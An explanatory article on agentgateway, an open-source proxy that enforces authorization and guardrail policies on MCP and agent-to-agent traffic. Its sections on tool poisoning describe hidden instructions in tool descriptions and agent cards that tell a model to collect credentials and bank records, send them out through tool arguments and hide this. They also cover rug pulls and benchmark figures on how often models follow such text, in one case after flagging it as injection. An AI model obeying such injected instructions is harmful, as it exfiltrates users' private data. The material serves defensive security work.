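# agentgateway: an open-source policy proxy for MCP and agent-to-agent traffic

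## What is agentgateway, and what is it meant to prevent?

Agentgateway is an open-source proxy that sits between AI agents and the tools, language models and other agents they call. An agent here is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the tool calls the model requests. Solo.io, a company that makes networking software for cloud applications, launched agentgateway in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Without a proxy, according to Baeke (2026) in *agentgateway*, every agent connects directly to every service and needs its own copy of the provider's key, and nobody can see in one place which models the agents use or what the calls cost. Agentgateway lets an operator check who is calling, refuse or change a request, and keep a log.

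### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Most of the security questions arise from traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic created for agents to discover and call tools. A tool can be anything from a weather lookup to a database query. A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, and the part of the agent that connects to it is the client.

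Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the two main messages in the exchange. The client first sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, a schema for its arguments, and a tool description, which explains what the tool does. The client puts these descriptions into the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model uses them to choose a tool. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. No person has to pick the tool, although the specification recommends that someone always be able to deny a call.

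An ordinary web proxy copes badly with this. Web services usually give each operation its own address, so a proxy can allow `/search` and block `/admin`. An MCP server reached over HTTP has one address for everything: Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires it, and Model Context Protocol (2025) had the same rule. Until July 2026 the tool's name appeared only in the body of the request. Suppose a server offers one tool that searches documents and another that deletes them. The calls would look like this, with the body on the right:

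```
POST /mcp    {"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "search_documents"}}
POST /mcp    {"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "delete_documents"}}
```

A proxy that reads only paths and headers can't tell the two requests apart, so it has to parse the body to pass the first and block the second. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) calls this expensive and fragile, and reports that in most cases companies never wrote rules to do it and let MCP traffic through ungoverned.

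Agentgateway is an MCP gateway, a proxy that parses MCP messages and applies policy to them. Suez (2026) explains in *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification* that such a gateway acts as the MCP server towards the agent and as a client towards the real servers behind it. It therefore handles both the agent's calls and the tool lists that the servers return.

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 narrowed the gap between the two kinds of proxy. Clients must now repeat the method and the tool's name in two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, and a server must reject a request whose headers disagree with its body. A plain proxy can now block a tool by name, but it has to check the protocol version first. A client on an older version can send headers that the server doesn't check against the body, and Körbächer warns that such a client would bypass the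 rule. The new headers don't cover tool descriptions, which are in the body of the server's reply.

The same revision made MCP stateless. Previously, a client opened with a handshake and could receive a session identifier that tied its later requests to one running copy of the server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Agentgateway 1.4, released a day before the specification, supports both the stateless version and the older one, according to Guan's *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (2026).

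### Unauthorised tool use and tool poisoning

Unauthorised tool use is a tool call that the caller should not be able to make. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing agentgateway* (2026), Lin Sun, Solo.io's head of open source, describes a typical setting, a company's internal platform with MCP servers for documentation search, ticket creation, deployment and database access. An agent that answers questions about the documentation should not be able to start a deployment. The MCP specification makes each server responsible for access control, so in Sun's example every team has to configure its own. A gateway provides one place to configure access control for all the servers.

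This can go wrong even when the caller isn't hostile. Solo.io's article *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical hospital with two billing tools, `admin-patientbilling` and `clinical-patientbilling`, whose names a model could easily confuse. If the agent has access to both, calling the wrong one by mistake exposes data it should never have accessed.

Tool poisoning instead targets the model, through instructions hidden in a tool's description or other metadata. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the technique in April 2025, and the Solo.io article gives the example of a tool that calculates investment growth. The tool's description opens with ordinary text about compound interest and lists the arguments, including an optional text field for "details". Further down, a block marked as important instructs the model to read the user's cloud credentials,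 bank records and browser cookies before any calculation and to pass what it finds in the "details" field. The block also tells the model not to mention the files.

The tool's code only calculates compound interest, so testing its output would reveal nothing wrong. The server would still receive the stolen data as an argument to a call that the user's agent was permitted to make, so a list of permitted callers is not enough to prevent the theft. The article offers this example as an illustration and reports no test of it. The attack succeeds only if the agent can read those files and the model follows the instructions in the text.

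A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it, because its description only has to be in the model's context. In another of the article's examples, a symptom checker's description includes an instruction to send all billing data from a separate, legitimate billing tool to an outside email address. Blocking calls to the symptom checker would not help if its description still reached the model.

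In a rug pull, a tool's owner offers a harmless tool, waits until people have approved it and come to rely on it, then changes its definition for the worse. MCP makes this possible because a server's list of tools may change over time. A server can notify clients that the list has changed, but the notification does not include the changes, so clients must fetch the list again to see them. A malicious server can also skip the notification. Caching, another addition of July 2026, can spread the damage. Körbächer points out that if a shared cache stores a tampered description marked as public, every client behind it receives that text until the entry expires.

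Solo.io's article uses "rug pull" more broadly, to include a tool whose description stays the same while its code starts collecting patient data. A proxy that compared old and new definitions would not detect that change.

The agentgateway *Introduction* claims that the project's authentication and access rules protect against tool poisoning. These rules can keep a distrusted tool away from an agent, but they do not, on their own, detect malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

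### From Solo.io to the Agentic AI Foundation

Sun dates the project's creation to March 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation takes over Solo.io’s open-source Agentgateway project* (2025) puts its launch in April. The Linux Foundation accepted it on 25 August 2025. The supporters whom the Linux Foundation (2025) quoted that day included Justin Cappos, a New York University professor who created several systems for securing software updates. He called agentgateway "a first step" that offered basic role-based access control and a view of what agents do on MCP servers, and said the field had many problems that nobody yet knew how to address.

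Solo.io wanted the project hosted by an organisation closer to its subject, so on 8 April 2026 it proposed agentgateway to the Agentic AI Foundation, the body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. The foundation's technical committee approved the proposal on 13 May and its governing board on 21 May, and Sun wrote about the move on 4 June. According to the foundation's announcement, *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, the project has more than 300 active contributors from over 60 organisations, including Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Releases are frequent. Version 1.4 came out on 27 July 2026, and by 10 November Baeke was running 1.7.0.

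Solo.io first considered Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy it had years of experience with. Sun (2025), in *Solo.io Contributes agentgateway to Linux Foundation*, says the company soon concluded that supporting agent protocols would require significantly re-architecting Envoy. The project's documentation gives the technical reasons. Envoy and similar proxies take a short request, pick one destination and forward it, but a single MCP request for a list of tools may require the proxy to query several servers, merge the replies and remove anything the caller isn't allowed to see. MCP clients and servers also kept long sessions open, and a server could send messages to the client unprompted.

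Part of that argument is out of date. The documentation still describes MCP as stateful, but since July 2026 that has been true only of older versions. The point about merging and filtering lists still holds. Envoy, however, has proved workable. Other developers built an AI gateway on it that offers MCP endpoints, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) announced in September that this project had reached stable releases and was joining the same foundation. Solo.io's verdict on Envoy is best read as an estimate of how much work using it would have taken.

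The company chose Rust for the new proxy because the language rules out many memory errors, and Sun calls performance and memory safety "non-negotiable" for such a system. The engineers could also follow the example of ztunnel, a small Rust proxy they had helped build for Istio, a system that secures traffic between services. In the project's own benchmarks, agentgateway handled about 500,000 requests per second over 512 connections. Those figures are for general traffic and don't measure the overhead of inspecting MCP messages.

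### What it carries and how to run it

Agentgateway carries ordinary HTTP and gRPC traffic (gRPC is a common protocol for calls between services), as well as calls to language models, MCP messages and messages between agents. Sun's reason for putting all of this in one program is that a company that runs agents also runs the services those agents depend on, and two gateways would mean two sets of access policies, two logins to configure and two streams of logs.

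An operator can put several MCP servers (called "targets" in agentgateway) behind one address. The agent connects once and receives a merged list of tools, and the operator can set rules for individual tools.

Agentgateway can run in two ways. In standalone mode, it is a single program or container that reads a configuration file. The file sets where the proxy listens, how it routes requests and which backend services it connects to. An operator can also edit the file through a web interface. Baeke runs this version on a personal machine so that agents under development don't need their own provider keys.

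The other mode is for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers across a group of machines. A separate program, the controller, watches the cluster for resources that describe gateways, routes and policies, and turns them into configuration for the proxies it runs. It can send them new settings without a restart. Since each policy is a text file, a team can keep it in version control, and Baeke's changes go through a review before they take effect. This is a real advantage over editing a live system when a rule controls which agent may reach a database. Baeke warns that agentgateway's own resource types are still in alpha and may change between versions.

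### What it does with agent-to-agent traffic

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol, started at Google, that lets one AI agent find another and send it work. For example, a general-purpose agent that struggles with a request can pass it to a specialized agent. An agent makes itself discoverable by publishing an agent card, a short structured document that lists its name, address, authentication methods and skills. Each skill has a description and often some examples.

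The calling agent's model reads the card to decide whether to delegate, so a card can carry poisoned text just as a tool description can. Solo.io's article includes a poisoned card for a financial adviser. Its description of a budgeting skill contains an instruction to find the user's financial files and send their contents out, encoded, inside budget recommendations.

Agentgateway forwards agent-to-agent (A2A) calls and rewrites the agent card so that other agents connect through the gateway. The original card contains the agent's own address, so a caller that received it would send its next request straight to the agent and bypass every policy on the gateway. Changing the address does not make the card's skill descriptions any safer. The setup is short. In an example from agentgateway's 2025 documentation, the operator marks a route as A2A traffic with the line `a2a: {}` and gives the address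 of the agent behind it, and a test client then reads the card through the gateway.

Most of the policies agentgateway currently lists for MCP and A2A services are general. An operator can require a JWT (a signed token that identifies the caller), consult an external authorisation service, limit the rate of requests or set timeouts. These policies can apply to a whole listening port, a route or a single service behind the gateway, and they let the operator control which callers can reach a given agent and how often.

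MCP also has its own authorisation policy on top of these. The list has no equivalent for A2A, whose only dedicated entry switches on the protocol's features. This suggests that dedicated A2A controls apply only to whole agents, so a caller with access to a billing agent can ask it for anything on its agent card. Agentgateway's general rules can read the body of a request, so an operator could try to write finer restrictions by hand, but would have to work out what the caller wants from the raw A2A message.

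## How does agentgateway control who can use which tool?

The operator writes agentgateway's rules for individual tools in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions, and the gateway evaluates them against each request. Jausovec's *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* describes a typical case with two MCP servers behind one address. Everyone can use the tools on `docs`, but only callers with the role `sre` (site reliability engineer) can use those on `operations`.

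### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer's agent calls a tool on `operations`. According to agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, the gateway works through these steps:

1. It validates the caller's token. Every later step can then use the token's claims, such as the caller's name and roles.
2. It evaluates any condition the operator has set on a target, and leaves out targets whose condition isn't true.
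3. It runs the request-phase guardrail processors, which can inspect the tool's arguments and reject or rewrite the request.
4. It checks the call against the MCP authorization rules.
5. It forwards the call to the target.
6. If the request was for a list of tools, step 4 had no single tool to check. The gateway instead removes forbidden tools from each target's reply and then merges the replies.
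7. It runs the response-phase guardrail processors on the result.

A call rejected in any of the first four steps never reaches the server. Guardrail processors run before the authorization check, so an external policy service may receive the arguments of a call that the authorization rules then reject.

When several targets share an address, agentgateway by default puts the target's name in front of each tool's name, so `search` on `docs` becomes `docs_search`. In step 6, it adds this prefix after filtering the list, so a rule that allows `search` should match a tool of that name on any target, including one the operator trusts less. Operators can avoid this by also naming the target in the rule.

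### Checking the token

The company's login system signs the token, a JWT, and agentgateway verifies the signature with that system's public keys. According to agentgateway's *MCP authentication*, the token's issuer must also match the configured one, and by default the token must have an expiry time that hasn't passed. The operator can also list accepted audiences, the services a token is meant for. Without that list, agentgateway would accept tokens that the same login system issued for other services. This step doesn't check the values of custom claims such as roles, so the operator needs authorization rules for those.

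The operator also chooses what happens to a request without a valid token. The default mode, `strict`, rejects it with HTTP status 401. In `optional` mode, a request with no token continues as anonymous, but agentgateway still rejects an invalid token. The `optional` mode suits a server with a few public tools. In `permissive` mode, agentgateway never rejects a request at this step.

Solo.io uses agentgateway to enforce strict authentication in front of the MCP servers that let its support agent search Slack, code and documentation. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Use agentgateway to Mediate MCP and LLM Traffic at Solo.io* (April 2026), Sun gives the configuration, which has no rules for individual tools, and lists fine-grained authorization for MCP tools among the things the company wanted to explore next. The article is therefore not evidence that Solo.io had tried per-tool rules on its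 own MCP traffic.

### Why agentgateway checks every call again

agentgateway applies MCP authorization rules at two points. When an agent asks for the list of tools, agentgateway removes those the caller may not use. It evaluates the rules again when the agent calls a tool.

Only the check on the call is a security boundary. Filtering hides a tool's name and description, but a client could still get the name from an old list or the server's public documentation, or guess it. If agentgateway only filtered lists, a call using that name would go through. Filtering is still useful because it keeps forbidden tools' descriptions out of the model's context, so the model is less likely to attempt calls that would fail.

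agentgateway's *Tool access* demonstrates both checks with GitHub's MCP server and two users, Alice and Bob. The only rule allows Alice to use `get_me`, a tool that returns the account's profile. Alice's list shrinks to that one tool, and a direct call to `search_repositories` with her token returns the error "unauthorized tool call". Bob has a valid token but gets an empty list. The guide's test of a direct call by Bob proves less, because its command also uses `search_repositories`, which the rule denies to Alice as well.

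### How the rules combine

Each rule has one of three effects. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* gives the order of evaluation, and Jausovec describes the same order for MCP:

- **Deny:** if any deny rule matches, agentgateway rejects the request.
- **Require:** if any require rule is not true, agentgateway rejects the request.
- **Allow:** if the policy contains allow rules, at least one must match.

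If there are no rules at all, agentgateway permits everything. The four rules below, adapted from Jausovec, use tools from a public test server:

```
- deny:    'mcp.tool.name == "toggle-simulated-logging"'
- require: 'has(jwt.sub)'
- allow:   'mcp.tool.name == "show-weather-dashboard" && jwt.sub == "release-agent"'
- allow:   'mcp.tool.name == "echo"'
```

The claim `jwt.sub` names the user or program that the token identifies. The rule `has(jwt.sub)` therefore requires a verified identity. If authentication is in optional mode, so that anonymous requests reach the rules, four sample requests have these results:

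| Caller | Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alice` | `echo` | Allowed | The last allow rule matches |
| `alice` | `show-weather-dashboard` | Rejected | No allow rule matches |
| `release-agent` | `toggle-simulated-logging` | Rejected | The deny rule matches |
| Anonymous | `echo` | Rejected | The require rule is not true |

The anonymous caller can't use `echo` because a require rule applies to every request, even though the rule that allows `echo` doesn't mention identity. In strict mode, the request would have failed earlier, at token validation.

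The deny rule doesn't change these results. Without it, the third request would still fail because no allow rule covers that tool. The deny rule would matter if someone later added a broad allow rule, such as one that gave `release-agent` every tool on the server.

MCP servers can provide prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (such as documents) as well as tools. Once a policy has an allow rule for one tool, callers lose access to everything else the server offers unless another rule allows it.

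A policy with only deny rules allows every other tool by default. Suppose a server offers ten tools and the operator denies two that change its settings. If the server's owner later adds `delete_documents`, every caller can use it immediately. Under an allowlist of named tools, the new tool would stay hidden and unusable until the operator added it. Jausovec recommends an allowlist when the server's tools change often or someone else controls the server.

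An allow rule that doesn't name a tool has a similar weakness. The rule `jwt.sub == "alice"` lets Alice use every tool on the server, including any the owner adds later.

### What a rule can read

An MCP authorization rule can check the tool's name, its target, the caller's identity and details of the HTTP request such as its headers, but not the tool's arguments. A rule can therefore control who uses a `deploy` tool, but can't allow deployments to a test system while blocking those to production. Jausovec recommends a guardrail processor for decisions that depend on arguments.

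Another option is a general authorization policy on the route, which can read a tool call's arguments according to the current edition of agentgateway's *MCP authorization*. In August 2026, agentgateway's *Variables and functions* described such policies as having no access to MCP fields, and in September, *MCP authorization* listed arguments as available only in access logs. The software has probably changed, so an operator should check the documentation for the installed version and test the rule.

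Testing matters because a rule can fail silently. If agentgateway can't evaluate an expression, it treats it as false. On a version that doesn't supply arguments, a deny rule that refers to them would never match, and the calls it should stop would go through. A require rule would block those calls, but it could also block requests for the list of tools. According to agentgateway's current *Variables and functions*, those requests have no tool or arguments for a route-level rule to read, so the rule has to make an exception for them.

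Agentgateway can check a policy's syntax before it starts, but this won't show whether the policy blocks the right calls. Jausovec recommends testing that after any change to the rules or to a server's tools by requesting the tool list, calling an allowed tool and trying to call a hidden one directly.

### Keeping servers and credentials apart

When a user asks for tools, agentgateway connects to a server and requests its tool list even if a rule hides all of that server's tools from the user. For example, it still contacts an `admin-tools` server when the request comes from an ordinary user who isn't allowed to see that server's tools.

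A target condition, which agentgateway's *Release notes* list as new in version 1.6, can prevent agentgateway from contacting a server. The operator attaches an expression to the target, such as one that is true only for administrators, and agentgateway evaluates it before making contact. If the evaluation fails, perhaps because the token has no roles, agentgateway leaves the target out. Conditions require at least two targets. Operators should base conditions on verified claims, because a client can put any value in a header.

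The documentation is inconsistent about how often agentgateway evaluates these conditions. According to *About MCP guardrails*, it evaluates them once, at the start of a stateful session. According to *Virtual MCP*, it evaluates them on every request and returns a 404 error if the selected targets have changed, so the client has to start a new session. If the first description is correct, `admin-tools` would remain part of the session even after an administrator loses that role. An operator can cover both possibilities by also putting the role check in an MCP authorization rule, which agentgateway evaluates on every call.

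The servers behind the gateway usually need credentials of their own. In Jausovec's example, the operator attaches the access token for `operations` to that target alone, so agentgateway never sends it to `docs`. According to agentgateway's *Backend authentication*, the gateway normally removes the caller's own credential from the request after validating it, so the MCP server doesn't receive it. However, an operator can choose to pass a JWT through. The credential also stays in the request if the operator uses a CEL expression to locate it, because agentgateway then can't tell which part to remove.

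If agentgateway adds the same key to every request it forwards to `operations`, the server can't use that key to tell an engineer from anyone else. The key doesn't restrict access either, so the authorization rules matter more. If the server needs to know who the user is, agentgateway can exchange the caller's token for a narrower one intended for that server.

### Logs and traces

Agentgateway logs each request. For a tool call, the default fields in its *MCP observability* include the MCP method, target, tool name and session identifier. If a tool turns out to be malicious, an investigator can use these fields to find the logged calls to it.

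The default MCP log fields don't include the caller's identity. To audit who used which tool, the operator has to add a claim from the token to the log, as Solo.io does with the user's email address. Logging tool arguments and results is also optional. It could reveal that an agent had sent stolen credentials in a field such as "details" in the investment calculator described earlier, but it would also copy those credentials into the log, which would then need protection.

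Since version 1.6, access logs can also record the results of list requests. This helps an investigator work out which tools a server offered at the time, as well as which ones the agent called.

Agentgateway can also export traces, which record a request's path through several services. Each trace includes the MCP method, the session identifier and the HTTP status. A 401 status means that authentication failed, and a 403 means that a general authorization rule refused the request. The log example in *MCP observability* contains a trace identifier, so an investigator can go from a suspicious log entry to the matching trace.

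A separate counter tracks requests by server, method and tool, which could reveal a sudden rise in calls. The logs go to the program's standard output, so an operator who wants a lasting audit record has to collect and store them.

### Where enforcement has failed

Several early versions of agentgateway did not enforce policies as operators would expect. agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.0.0 describe an error in deny-only policies on Kubernetes. A policy that denied one tool blocked all of them, because agentgateway did not apply the correct default when there were no allow rules. Upgrading to a corrected version therefore widened access, since the same policy then blocked only the named tool.

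The old authentication default was more dangerous because it let in requests with no valid credentials. Before 1.0.0, operators who configured MCP authentication without choosing a mode got permissive mode. They now get strict mode. The release also made agentgateway reject requests when the configuration points to a missing or invalid external authorization service. Earlier versions skipped the check and let those requests through. They also evaluated MCP policies only at the start of a session, so revoking access to a tool did not affect a client that was already connected. Agentgateway now evaluates these policies on every request.

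Identity checks like the one in the worked example also had a problem. In version 0.11 and earlier, `has(jwt.sub)` was true even for a request with no token, so a require rule that relied on it would have let anonymous callers through.

In August 2026, Aonan Guan, who leads security at Wyze Labs, reported two further flaws in which agentgateway forwarded something different from what it had checked. One affected rules that inspect request bodies. If a body was larger than agentgateway's buffer, the rule received only the first part, with no sign that anything was missing, but agentgateway forwarded the whole body. Version 1.4.0 gives a rule the body only if it is complete, and otherwise the rule's expression fails to evaluate. Since version 1.6, agentgateway has rejected MCP requests whose bodies exceed the buffer limit.

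The other flaw affected stateful sessions when an operator had several backends on different routes. Agentgateway did not check that a resumed session belonged to the backend selected for the current request. It could therefore apply one route's authorization rules while using a connection opened through another, so a lenient policy could govern calls to a sensitive server. The project published this as advisory GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, with a CVSS severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Version 1.4.0 stores the backend with each session and rejects a request that doesn't match it. The developers also added a regression test.

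Even with the fix for request bodies, a deny rule that agentgateway can't evaluate does not block the request. agentgateway's *Authorization* gives the example of an operator who wants to admit only the group `eng` and writes a deny rule for any other group. If a token has no group claim, the rule does not match, and the caller may get in. Repeated headers can cause a similar failure, because agentgateway then gives the rule a list of values, which never equals the single value the rule specifies. For conditions that every request must meet, the developers recommend require rules. A rule that requires the group to be `eng` rejects a token with no group.

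## How much protection does agentgateway give against tool poisoning?

On its own, agentgateway protects the model from a poisoned tool description only if its authorization rules hide the tool. It can also send the descriptions, arguments and results of tools the agent is allowed to use to an outside service for inspection, but the operator has to supply that service.

### What name-based rules can stop

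Suppose an agent answers customers' questions about savings, and its allowlist contains two tools, `calculate_growth` and `search_documents`. An attacker controls the server that provides `calculate_growth`.

The attacker could add a new tool, `convert_currency`, with malicious instructions in its description. The allowlist doesn't include that tool, so agentgateway removes it from the tool list before the list reaches the client. The model therefore never reads the instructions, so this works even against a description that would do harm without anyone calling the tool.

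The attacker might put instructions in the description of `calculate_growth`, where the model will read them, to send the customer's records to an outside address with `send_email`. If the model tries this, agentgateway rejects the call because `send_email` isn't on the allowlist. However, the instructions remain in the model's context, and the attacker could just as easily have named a tool that the agent is allowed to use.

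The attacker can avoid the forbidden call by asking the agent to put the records in one of the calculator's own arguments, like the "details" field in Solo.io's example. Name-based rules allow this because the agent is calling a permitted tool. In current versions, a route-level rule can check the arguments, but whoever writes it has to know in advance what stolen data would look like.

The operator might also approve the calculator while its description is harmless, only for the description to change a month later. The tool's name stays the same, so the allowlist still matches and the new text goes straight to the model.

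An allowlist reduces the number of tools whose text the operator has to trust, but it doesn't check the text of the tools it allows.

### Inspecting what messages contain

Version 1.3 of agentgateway introduced ExtMCP, an interface to an external policy service that makes decisions about MCP messages. According to the release notes, the service can base a decision on the tool and its arguments. The operator configures the service as a guardrail processor.

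Christian Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the two calls that the service has to answer. `CheckRequest` carries a message on its way to the MCP server, and `CheckResponse` carries the server's reply. The operator chooses which MCP methods to check and in which direction. To catch poisoned descriptions, the service needs to see the replies to `tools/list`. On Kubernetes, the relevant part of a policy could look like this:

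```
guardrails:
  processors:
  - methods:
      tools/list: Response
      tools/call: Request
    remote:
      backendRef:
        name: description-checker
        port: 9001
      failureMode: FailClosed
```

With these settings, agentgateway sends `description-checker` every tool list before it reaches the client and every tool call before it reaches the MCP server. The service can pass a message unchanged, reject it, or mutate it by returning an altered version for agentgateway to use instead.

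When a tool description is poisoned, mutating the tool list is more useful than rejecting it. If one tool in fifty is malicious, rejecting the list would leave the agent with no tools, whereas mutation lets the service remove that tool or cut the malicious instructions from its description. A client could still call the removed tool by name, so the service should reject those calls too. The service also receives the arguments when it checks `tools/call`, so it could look for credentials in a field such as "details".

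Agentgateway makes a single `CheckResponse` call for a merged tool list, so the service can spot a description on one server that gives instructions about a tool on another. Agentgateway filters the list for the caller before making this call, so the service can't assume that a missing tool has been removed from the server.

The `failureMode` setting decides what happens if the service is unreachable or returns an invalid answer. `FailClosed`, the default, rejects the message. `FailOpen` lets it through, so the agent would keep running without this protection during an outage. Neither setting takes effect while agentgateway is waiting for an answer, and agentgateway's *Set up MCP guardrails* warns that there is no timeout by default. A slow service can leave the agent's request hanging unless the operator sets one.

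The same guide includes a sample policy service that rejects calls to any tool with "forbidden" in its name and appends a tag to every description. The sample shows that the connection works but doesn't detect poisoning, and the guide tells operators to build their own service. According to the current documentation, operators can also write a processor in CEL for simple jobs such as masking a field, and agentgateway evaluates it itself.

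Agentgateway has separate prompt guards for traffic between an agent and its language model. Version 1.7.0, released on 27 October, makes these guards inspect tool outputs by default, according to Agent Security Index's *Best Open-Source MCP Gateways in 2026* (2026). That could catch instructions hidden in a tool's output if the agent's calls to the model also go through agentgateway. The index doesn't mention tool descriptions, which reach the model separately from outputs.

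### Comparing a tool with its approved version

To detect a rug pull, a gateway needs a record of the approved tool definition. In *Prevent MCP Tool Poisoning With a Registration Workflow*, Posta proposed a way to create and use this record, with a hypothetical bank as the example. A developer submits a new MCP server to an internal portal, which scans its dependencies and tool descriptions and looks for names that resemble those of existing tools. A security team then reviews any tool that asks for elevated permissions, such as access to customers' financial data. Once the tool is approved, the portal signs it and its description and stores the signature in a catalogue. Whenever an agent requests the tool list, the gateway checks the descriptions against the catalogue and removes or flags any that don't match.

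This would catch the calculator whose description changed after a month. If the description was malicious from the start, the scan or the reviewers would have to detect it before the portal signed it. A calculator needs no special permissions, so in Posta's example it would probably never reach a human reviewer.

Agentgateway provides a point where a tool's definition could be compared with an approved copy, but none of the MCP filters in its documentation makes that comparison, and the release notes for version 1.6 don't list it as a new feature. The operator has to implement it in the policy service.

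Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit could fill part of this gap. A draft specification from the toolkit's developers, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), describes a scanner that stores two SHA-256 hashes for each tool, one of its description and one of its argument schema. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the hash. When the scanner next checks the tool, it recomputes both hashes and reports a critical threat if either has changed.

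A changed hash doesn't show whether an edit is malicious or corrects a spelling mistake, so someone has to review every change. The specification requires the scanner to update the version of the stored fingerprint when it reports a change. If an implementation replaces the old hashes at the same time, the altered tool will pass the next check. An operator should therefore block the tool from the first warning until a reviewer approves the new text.

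Fingerprints don't help if the first version was already malicious, so the scanner also examines the text. It looks for invisible characters, encoded passages, commands addressed to the model and web addresses that could be used to send data out. It also flags a tool whose name is within two single-character edits of a tool name on another server, such as `serch_documents` for `search_documents`. If the operator supplies no patterns, the scanner uses built-in ones, and the specification recommends logging a warning that these are only sample rules.

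### Sequences of permitted calls

Posta connects the toolkit to agentgateway mainly to address a different weakness in services that judge calls one at a time, which can miss a harmful sequence. An agent might read a configuration file, query a database for credentials and then call an outside web address. An operator could have good reasons to permit each call, so such a service would pass all three.

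The toolkit implements an approach called Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), in which the policy service keeps a history of the agent's calls and compares the next one with what the user asked for. If an agent has just read customers' personal data, the service can refuse an email to an outside address that it would normally allow. It can also allow a call that it would normally block, such as deleting database records, if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. When the history isn't enough to decide, the service can suspend the call and ask a person.

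This could help against tool poisoning because the service can react to what the model does after reading the malicious text, without having to recognise the text itself. Deciding what the user intended is difficult, especially when a legitimate task also involves reading private data and sending some of it elsewhere. Posta has published a demonstration of the toolkit working with agentgateway, but gives no figures for how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate calls it blocks.

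### How often poisoning works

Poisoned tools turn up on real servers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen MCP servers. The reliability of that figure depends on the scanner's accuracy.

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the agent. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients, and the success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Desktop to 100% on Cursor, a coding tool. Four attacks are too few to measure these rates precisely.

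Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a much larger test in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They connected each agent to a malicious MCP server and a legitimate one with five working tools, planted a secret in a file and gave the agent a harmless task. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used an agent framework, and the other called the model directly. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker's purpose, such as reading the planted file, or if the attacker's web server received a request.

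Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's web server in 12.1% of those successes. That share was low because the test was designed so that the malicious server's own tools only recorded calls and forwarded nothing.

The choice of model made by far the largest difference. The attack success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions, and nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

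The test didn't include a gateway, but its records roughly indicate what an allowlist would miss. In 1,067 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. If an operator had approved those tools, name-based rules would have let the calls through. An allowlist would have been more effective against attacks that used the legitimate server's `http_post` tool, if the agent didn't need that tool.

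Shaikh and Montaruli also measured how well a simple scanner detects poisoned descriptions. It searched for instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters, all of which a policy service behind agentgateway could easily check. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). At that rate, an operator with 200 harmless tools would have about 14 false alarms to review. Six of the nine wrongly flagged descriptions recommended another tool by name, which is ordinary advice in a tool description.

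Some of the 25 attacks that the scanner missed put their instructions outside the description, for example in a tool's result. Others phrased them as company policy, wrote them in another language or used invisible characters. Attacks that combined Chinese or German text with claims of authority were among the most effective, succeeding 66.0% of the time across the set-ups. The scanner relied on fixed patterns, so these results don't show how well a language model would do the same job.

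### The test that included agentgateway

In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed agentgateway and six other MCP gateways between agents and their tools. The benchmark includes 150 tasks with an indirect attack. The attack comes through a malicious tool in 102 of them and through content the agent encounters while it works in the other 48. The researchers ran each test once.

Four of the gateways, including agentgateway, show the model every available tool at once. The other three let the model search for tools, so it reads fewer descriptions. The table gives the share of indirect attacks that succeeded:

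| Agent | Agentgateway | Average of the four full-list gateways | Average of the three search-based gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.1 | 61.3% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 | 41.3% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

Agentgateway did about as well as the other gateways that show the full list of tools. The search-based gateways look much safer, but with GPT-5.1 part of their advantage came from agents struggling to use the search tools and failing at ordinary tasks too. The GPT-5.4 row is a fairer comparison because agents completed over 85% of ordinary tasks on average with either type of gateway. In that row, the difference between the two types came almost entirely from malicious tools.

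All seven gateways ran in their default configuration, which for agentgateway means no allowlist and no policy service. Its figures therefore apply only to an operator who installs it and adds no protection. The benchmark has no run without a gateway, so the figures also don't show whether agentgateway makes an agent safer or less safe than a direct connection. Measuring the protection agentgateway can offer would require running the same attacks with an allowlist and with a policy service.

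### Traffic that never reaches the gateway

Even a perfect policy service could check only the traffic that passes through agentgateway. An MCP server can run as a local program that exchanges messages directly with the agent, as the servers in Shaikh and Montaruli's test did. If a developer connects such a server without routing it through agentgateway, the gateway's rules don't apply to it.

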